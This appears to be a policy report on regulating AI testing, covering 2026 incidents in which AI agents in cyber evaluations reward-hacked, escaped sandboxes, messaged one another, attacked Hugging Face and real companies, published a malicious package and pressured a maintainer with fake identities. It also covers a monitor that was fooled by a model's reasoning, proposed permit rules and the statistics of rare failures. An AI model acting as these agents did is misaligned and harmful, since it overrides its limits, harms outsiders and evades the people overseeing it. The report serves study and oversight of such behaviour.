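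OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. Many agents already had the right flag but thought the scoring program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face had no effect on their scores.

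One agent noted in its written reasoning that it was attacking Hugging Face, an unrelated outside service, arguably without authorisation, and considered the goal worth the risk. Others read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in.

One of OpenAI's teams had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those findings were. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not applied it to these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

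OpenAI has since locked away the research model's weights and begun moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes. It now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, during all training and evaluation that involves tool use. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. The company also paused some of its training.

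### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into three real organisations. All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a contractor. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

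The most serious breach, in Anthropic's judgement, happened when Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. It attacked the real company in four runs, and it reached a database that held several hundred rows of customer and business data. It also deleted a user's account in at least one run.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software repository, where it remained for less than an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to access the company's database. In the remaining case, an unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real.

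Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the search, and contacted the organisations four days later. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In August, while assembling records for METR, the company found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it. A fault in the testing software kept it from stopping, so it continued and broke into outside systems, though it tried to give up seven more times.

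In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. It revised this view in September after a fuller investigation, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about possible harm.

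Some of the evidence came from replays of the incidents, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed what it could see, and watched what it did next. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. In the replays, it accessed or attacked the company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced the figure to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

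Clearly stating what was off limits would probably have prevented the attacks by Opus 4.7. This is less certain for Mythos 5, which found reasons to disregard much of what it saw.

### The UK institute's tests on the open internet

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

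In the most serious case, an agent powered by Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages to other people, some containing harmful files. It left notes inviting other agents to reuse the accounts it had created, and some later did.

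AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. It acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that went beyond the task, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are not reliable estimates of how often each model would act beyond its task elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents built on what it had left behind.

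In some runs, faulty instructions had led agents to think that they could not solve the task within its limits. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. Given the unrestricted access and the disabled filters, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. His criticism is fair, but the setup was common practice. AISI said it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

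The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, along with checks that each task has a legitimate solution. On the day it published its findings, a second testing organisation disclosed further attempts by OpenAI and Anthropic models to compromise outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

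### Whether these tests amounted to deployment

All of these were tests in purpose and setting. They had some of the physical effects of deployment but none of its benefits, and they did not obviously make deployment harder to refuse.

| Tests | Effects of use | Benefits of use | Pressure towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluations | Yes: outside servers breached and private data taken | None | None apparent, and OpenAI paused some training |
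| Anthropic's evaluations | Yes: outside organisations breached and a user's account deleted | None | None apparent, and Anthropic halted cyber evaluations |
| AISI's evaluations | In part: agents deceived or approached real people, but the main attacks failed | None | None apparent |

Hugging Face's staff had to find and contain an intruder, as in any other attack, and it would have made no difference to them that someone else was conducting research. Neither they nor the people AISI's agents contacted had agreed to take part.

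The tests were also more dangerous to outsiders than a normal release would have been, and were most like deployment by a criminal with an unfiltered copy of the model. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Anthropic says the filters on its released models would have blocked its three main incidents.

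None of the testers gained the practical benefit of an attack, since they neither sold the stolen data nor charged for the agents' work. The evaluations were deployment-relevant tests because of what the testers learned about their models.

The incidents seem to have slowed deployment, at least for a while, but that depended on people finding out about them. If OpenAI had treated the July breach as a minor fault and carried on, the same tests could have supported a release by showing how capable the model was.

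A ban on release would not have applied to these evaluations, and none of them was deployment as California defines the term. A purpose test would not have caught them either, because the testers were sincere about their purpose. The evaluations fail only a test of containment, much as a field trial of a self-spreading organism does.

### Whether better containment or simulation is enough

Developers can reply that better engineering would solve the problem without new limits on testing. This is most convincing for Anthropic's incidents, which the company believes would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It is less convincing for AISI, which deliberately used an open connection, though it could have restricted it.

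OpenAI's case is the hardest for this argument. The company had isolated its agents and tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. A better sandbox would have fewer such flaws, but the next model will be better at finding them. Isolation therefore needs support from monitoring and the model's own restraint.

Evaluators can use simulation to study that restraint without putting anyone at risk. They can build an imitation internet in which companies, websites and people are computer-generated, then see whether an agent attacks them. In September 2026, for example, AISI found in simulations that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models did.

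Anthropic used the same approach to recreate its own incidents. In 150 runs of an exercise that could be solved only by exceeding the permitted limits, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs. The company also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried it out, but a model deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs. Developers can use comparisons like these to detect problems in training without harming a real company.

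The percentages are hard to interpret. The program that ran Anthropic's simulation tried to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the numbers. In every run where a model did severe harm, its reasoning also correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Evaluators can't easily tell whether such a model would stop if the people were real, or would convince itself that they weren't, as Mythos 5 did in the actual incident.

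The error can also go in the other direction, because a model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better than it would with a customer. A simulated result can therefore overstate or understate how well the model will behave in use.

More realistic simulations would reduce the problem. A language model writes the messages from simulated people, and they read that way, which can reveal that the situation is simulated. Evaluators can draw on records of real work instead. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent.

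Evaluators may still learn some things only from real systems. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, because nobody had thought to. Once evaluators know about such cases, they can add them to their simulations, as Anthropic has done. But the chance of an unexpected finding is a weak reason to run live tests on strangers, especially while evaluators can still invent many more kinds of simulation.

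Live tests are better justified when the question is about the outside world, such as whether a bank's defences would stop an AI agent. The bank can find out by agreeing to a test attack. Companies already hire people to attack their systems under contracts that specify what they may touch, and the same arrangement could cover an AI agent.

### What a permit could require

A government could make simulation the default and require a permit whenever a highly capable model with reduced safeguards could run programs on a system that might reach the outside world. Tests without tools, such as written questions, would not need a permit. Applicants for live tests would have to explain why a simulation could not answer the question, much as scientists must explain under the annex on ocean fertilization why they could not use other methods.

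The rule should cover training as well as evaluation. OpenAI's agents first discovered how to exchange messages and reach the internet in training runs in May, weeks before the evaluations that led to the breach. If only evaluations needed a permit, a company could avoid the requirement by running the same tasks as reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes conditions that the company now sets for outside organisations testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Several would work as permit terms:

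- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model itself, and evaluators verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Evaluators confirm that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the setting, which may be wrong.
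- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes beyond its limits.

A regulator would need to be careful about letting the monitor read the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A permit could therefore require a second monitor that sees only the model's actions. It could also require a working way for the model to abandon a task, which the early version of Opus 4.6 did not have.

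Anthropic's conditions do not mention consent from outsiders. A permit for a live test could limit agents to systems whose owners had agreed in writing, and require an emergency contact and a promise to pay for any damage. EU law already requires informed consent for some real-world tests of high-risk AI. But consent can't justify tests in public spaces such as a software repository, because nobody can identify in advance everyone who might install a package. The permit should forbid agents to publish anything there.

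Reporting would need to begin before anyone gets hurt. If OpenAI had been required to report the forbidden internet access in May, a regulator could have asked whether it was safe to continue. After a breach, the first duty should be to tell the victims, because Hugging Face spent days not knowing whether it was dealing with a criminal.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. Anthropic's change of view between July and September shows why both early disclosure and a longer investigation are useful. Its quick disclosure let others check their own tests, but its first explanation was too favourable to its models.

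By 31 August Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations under its new conditions. METR had not yet begun its independent investigation, for which Anthropic later agreed to give METR at least eight weeks. Anthropic had good reason to restart, since a developer that stops testing knows less about the models it is training and selling. But it wrote the conditions itself and decided alone that they were sufficient. Under a permit system, a regulator would make that decision, and could let simulations resume within days while live tests waited for the investigation. The same rules should apply to public bodies, since AISI's tests were among those that reached real people.

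## How many trials a safety claim needs

A regulator who issues permits for testing also has to decide when a developer has tested enough, which is hard when the failures that matter are rare. A model can have no failures in a small test and still fail thousands of times in use. A test large enough to rule this out may be as large as the deployment it is meant to justify.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

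(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 300 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that. If the system fails once during testing, testers need about 470 trials in total to make the same claim.

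By the same rule, testers need 3N trials without a failure to show that a system will fail less than once on average in N uses, so the test must be three times as large as the deployment that follows.

### What test drives can show

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper from RAND, an American research organisation. They asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers, who in 2013 were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove itself about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

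That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers. The hundred cars could cover that in just over two months, but they would need to drive further if they injured anyone. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety, for injuries or for deaths.

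Companies have since driven much further. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the 2016 minimum. Over that distance, it reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. An independent study, described in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million earlier miles. The study could not assess other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

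These results are good evidence that the cars injure fewer people, but they do not settle whether the cars kill fewer. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. The human death rate also varies between places, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and includes no city with much snow. Waymo combines miles from all versions of its software. This is sensible because dividing the record would leave too few miles for each version, but a regulator who wanted proof about the latest version alone would have to restart the count from zero.

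Waymo gathered most of this evidence by running a taxi service. The service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. California's permits for testing and deployment made the early stages easier to control, but the answer about serious injuries came from deployment, and any answer about deaths will too.

### Three million conversations

For an AI model, a trial might be one conversation. To show that a chatbot gives dangerous help in fewer than one conversation in a million, a developer needs about three million conversations without a failure, drawn from realistic use. This is feasible because a computer can generate the conversations and another model can check them.

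But if the chatbot handles 1.2 billion conversations a week, it could pass the test perfectly and still fail up to 1,200 times a week, which is a rate of one in a million. To show that it would fail less than once a week on average, the developer would need 3.6 billion conversations without a failure, or three weeks of the service's entire traffic. Whether 1,200 failures are tolerable depends on the kind of failure. People can put up with 1,200 rude answers, but even one usable set of instructions for spreading a disease may be too many.

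Tests of agents are usually much smaller because each task takes longer. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra used a little over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Even if a model completed all of them without a failure, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on its failure rate.

The calculation also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones, which is often false for AI. Once a model is released, people look for ways around its safeguards, and anyone who finds a prompt that works can post it online. A request that appeared once in a million conversations during the test may then appear thousands of times a day. The model may also behave better during the test than after release if it can recognise that it is being tested.

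Trials must also be independent, and conversations with the same model often aren't. Suppose a developer makes its three million conversations by rewording each of 3,000 requests a thousand times. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, the developer has only 3,000 independent trials and can claim only a rate below one in 1,000. Trials also aren't independent if agents can influence one another. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had created, so one agent's misconduct made further misconduct more likely.

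An average can also hide a dangerous setting. Anthropic's first search of 141,006 evaluation runs found only three incidents, all in exercises where the models had internet access by mistake. Break-ins look very rare when averaged over all the runs, but a developer planning to give agents internet access would learn little from that average.

The number of trials needed also depends on how many failures the checking program catches. If it catches only half, n conversations with no detected failures show a failure rate below 6/n instead of 3/n, so the test has to be twice as long to support the same claim.

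Developers can reduce the number of trials they need by choosing harder conversations. If the selected requests were a hundred times as likely to cause a failure as ordinary ones, 30,000 conversations without a failure would be as informative as three million ordinary ones. But it is hard to know how much more likely the selected requests are to cause a failure.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

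Another reply is that testers can learn about rare failures without waiting for one. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to do this from a much smaller sample (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer to a given request its elicitation probability. A tester who makes each request once will usually record a refusal, whether this chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The tester can tell the two apart by repeating the request many times. Sometimes the tester can instead calculate directly how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.

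The tester then looks at the riskiest requests. The riskiest of 1,000 requests usually has a higher elicitation probability than the riskiest of 100. The researchers found that if the highest probability is written as 10⁻ˣ, x shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of requests is multiplied by ten.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, so x is 4, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 1,000 attempts, so x is 3. The tenfold increase in requests has reduced x by a quarter. If the same pattern holds, x should be 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.7 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then produce a harmful answer about once in 50 attempts, even though the tester may never have seen a harmful answer.

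The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in each sample. They could then estimate how many requests would exceed a chosen level of risk and how likely the model was to give at least one harmful answer during a deployment. That likelihood can be high even if no single request is very risky, because small chances add up over many requests.

In their main experiment, they generated 100,000 requests for instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared these with what happened in up to 90,000 others. In 72 per cent of cases, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true figure. The typical error was still large, at a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. The new method underestimated the true figure,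 which is the more dangerous mistake, in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler one.

The main experiment mostly measured the chance of one exact harmful answer, which is easy to calculate but misses answers that say the same thing in different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a word that would indicate useful instructions. The typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5. They also asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying data out of a system, varying the model's background instructions 100,000 times. Their forecasts of its most extreme response were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when the model had never preferred a harmful choice in the sample. A model's choice on such a question may differ from what it would do as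 an agent with real tools.

This is useful evidence that a clean test contains more information than the rule of three uses. But the forecasts covered deployments at most about a thousand times as large as the sample, and going from 1,000 test requests to 1.2 billion conversations means extrapolating by a factor of more than a million. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, which is plausible but much less certain than their results within the range they tested. The forecast is based on the ten riskiest requests, so it can be badly wrong if the sample misses an unusual kind of attack.

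The method also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, and that attackers do not learn from their failures. It therefore helps account for the size of a deployment, but much less for how users adapt. It would also be expensive for agents, because estimating the chance that a week-long task goes wrong would require running it many times.

The researchers suggest two remedies that involve real users. A developer could take its test requests from a small trial release, and could keep updating the forecast during deployment to estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk. Both would give a developer a reason to release a model to a few people first.

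### The limited releases of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in this way on 7 April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, and gave selected firms access so they could strengthen their defences. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and reports that more than 40 other organisations maintaining critical software also got access.

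Anthropic called the release a "gated research preview", but the partners used the model for real work. They scanned their own software and, within about two months, found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners were also using the model to write fixes and check new software before shipping it. On 2 June the company invited about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

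In principle, partners also had to pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of text) that the model read and $125 for each million it wrote, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover usage.

Anthropic set no end date. It wanted to make similar abilities generally available once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse, and it later did so with the Claude Fable models, which block or limit help in risky areas. The less restricted versions still require vetting. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that vetted security teams and life scientists can now buy access to the preview's third successor, at less than a third of the original price.

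Google's limited release was shorter. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon and offered it first to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind programme. Google claimed that the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vetted the organisations, restricted access to approved teams and prohibited them from reselling or sharing it.

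Less than two weeks later, on 13 October, Google released the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* names Deloitte and LexisNexis among the early customer testers. It also reports that Google would open Fairwind to hundreds more partners, who get a version without the cyber safeguards. This more dangerous version therefore stayed restricted after the ordinary model's general release.

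### What evidence a limited release can supply

A release like Mythos Preview could in principle be large enough to show a low failure rate. Suppose a typical security task has the model read 200,000 tokens and write 200,000. Each task would cost $30 at the original price, so $100 million in credits would pay for about 3.3 million tasks. If someone checked them all and found that the model never exceeded its limits, Anthropic could claim a failure rate below one in a million for that kind of work.

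The claim would not hold for public users. Anthropic chose its partners because it trusted them, so they were unlikely to try to use the model for crime. Their work could show how often the model damaged a system by mistake or attacked something outside its task, but it could hardly show whether safeguards would stop a criminal, which was Anthropic's condition for general release. To learn that, a developer needs skilled people to try to defeat the safeguards in a contained setting, and their success rate is better evidence than millions of honest requests.

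Google's first stage also lasted 13 days, which is very short for measuring rare failures. The defenders would have needed about 230,000 uses a day to reach three million. A short release can still reveal common faults and serious flaws that nobody had thought to test for, and Google may have wanted nothing more from it.

### Which features make a release a test

A developer that calls a limited release a test should be able to state the question it will answer. "What can we learn from early users?" is too vague, because any use will answer it. If the question is "Does the model exceed its permissions in fewer than one task in 100,000?", the developer can calculate that it needs about 300,000 tasks, provided none fails. Fifty organisations each running 1,000 tasks a week would complete them in six weeks. A regulator can use the same calculation to justify limiting the number of users and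 the duration, since the question does not explain access that continues for a year after it has been answered.

Limiting the number of users does not by itself make a release a test, since some deployed products have only a few dozen customers. A test also needs monitoring, because a lack of recorded failures is not evidence of safety if nobody looked for them. But monitoring does not make a release a test either, since developers also monitor ordinary products. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its current Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

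The developer should also decide in advance what would end the test, both to protect people and to keep the statistics valid. A model that fails at exactly the rate the test is meant to exclude has a 5 per cent chance of completing a run without failure. If the developer makes a small repair after each failure, starts again, and reports only the run that succeeds, the model has about a 40 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts, even if the repairs achieve nothing. A regulator would therefore need to see the failed runs as well.

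Payment suggests deployment because the developer is already getting one of the benefits of deploying the model. It isn't decisive, since a developer might charge only enough to cover its computing costs, or give away a finished product to win customers. Reliance is stronger evidence. A company that puts the model's repairs into live software is using the model for its practical effect, and people outside the company depend on the result. Reliance also makes a test harder to stop. When export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 temporarily, it apologised to customers for the disruption.

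| Feature | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Stated question | A general promise to share lessons, with no target failure rate in the announcements |
| Limit on users | About 50 organisations, then about 200 |
| Stopping rule | A condition for wider release, but none announced for ending access |
| Payment | Yes, with large credits |
| Reliance | Yes, for finding and repairing flaws in live software |
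| Planned end | None |

Mythos Preview had these features, so it was a deployment, although a restricted one. Anthropic openly said its purpose was to let defenders repair their software before attackers had similar tools. That is a good reason for a limited release, but it is a reason to use the model rather than study it. A strict research-only restriction would have needed an exception for urgent defensive work, and calling the release research would have hidden that lawmakers had to choose whether to allow one.

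A release can be both a test and a deployment, as Waymo's taxi service was. Under laws that exempt evaluation, such as California's SB 53, whether such a release counts as a deployment should normally depend on whether people rely on the system, because a failure does the same harm whether or not the developer is counting failures.
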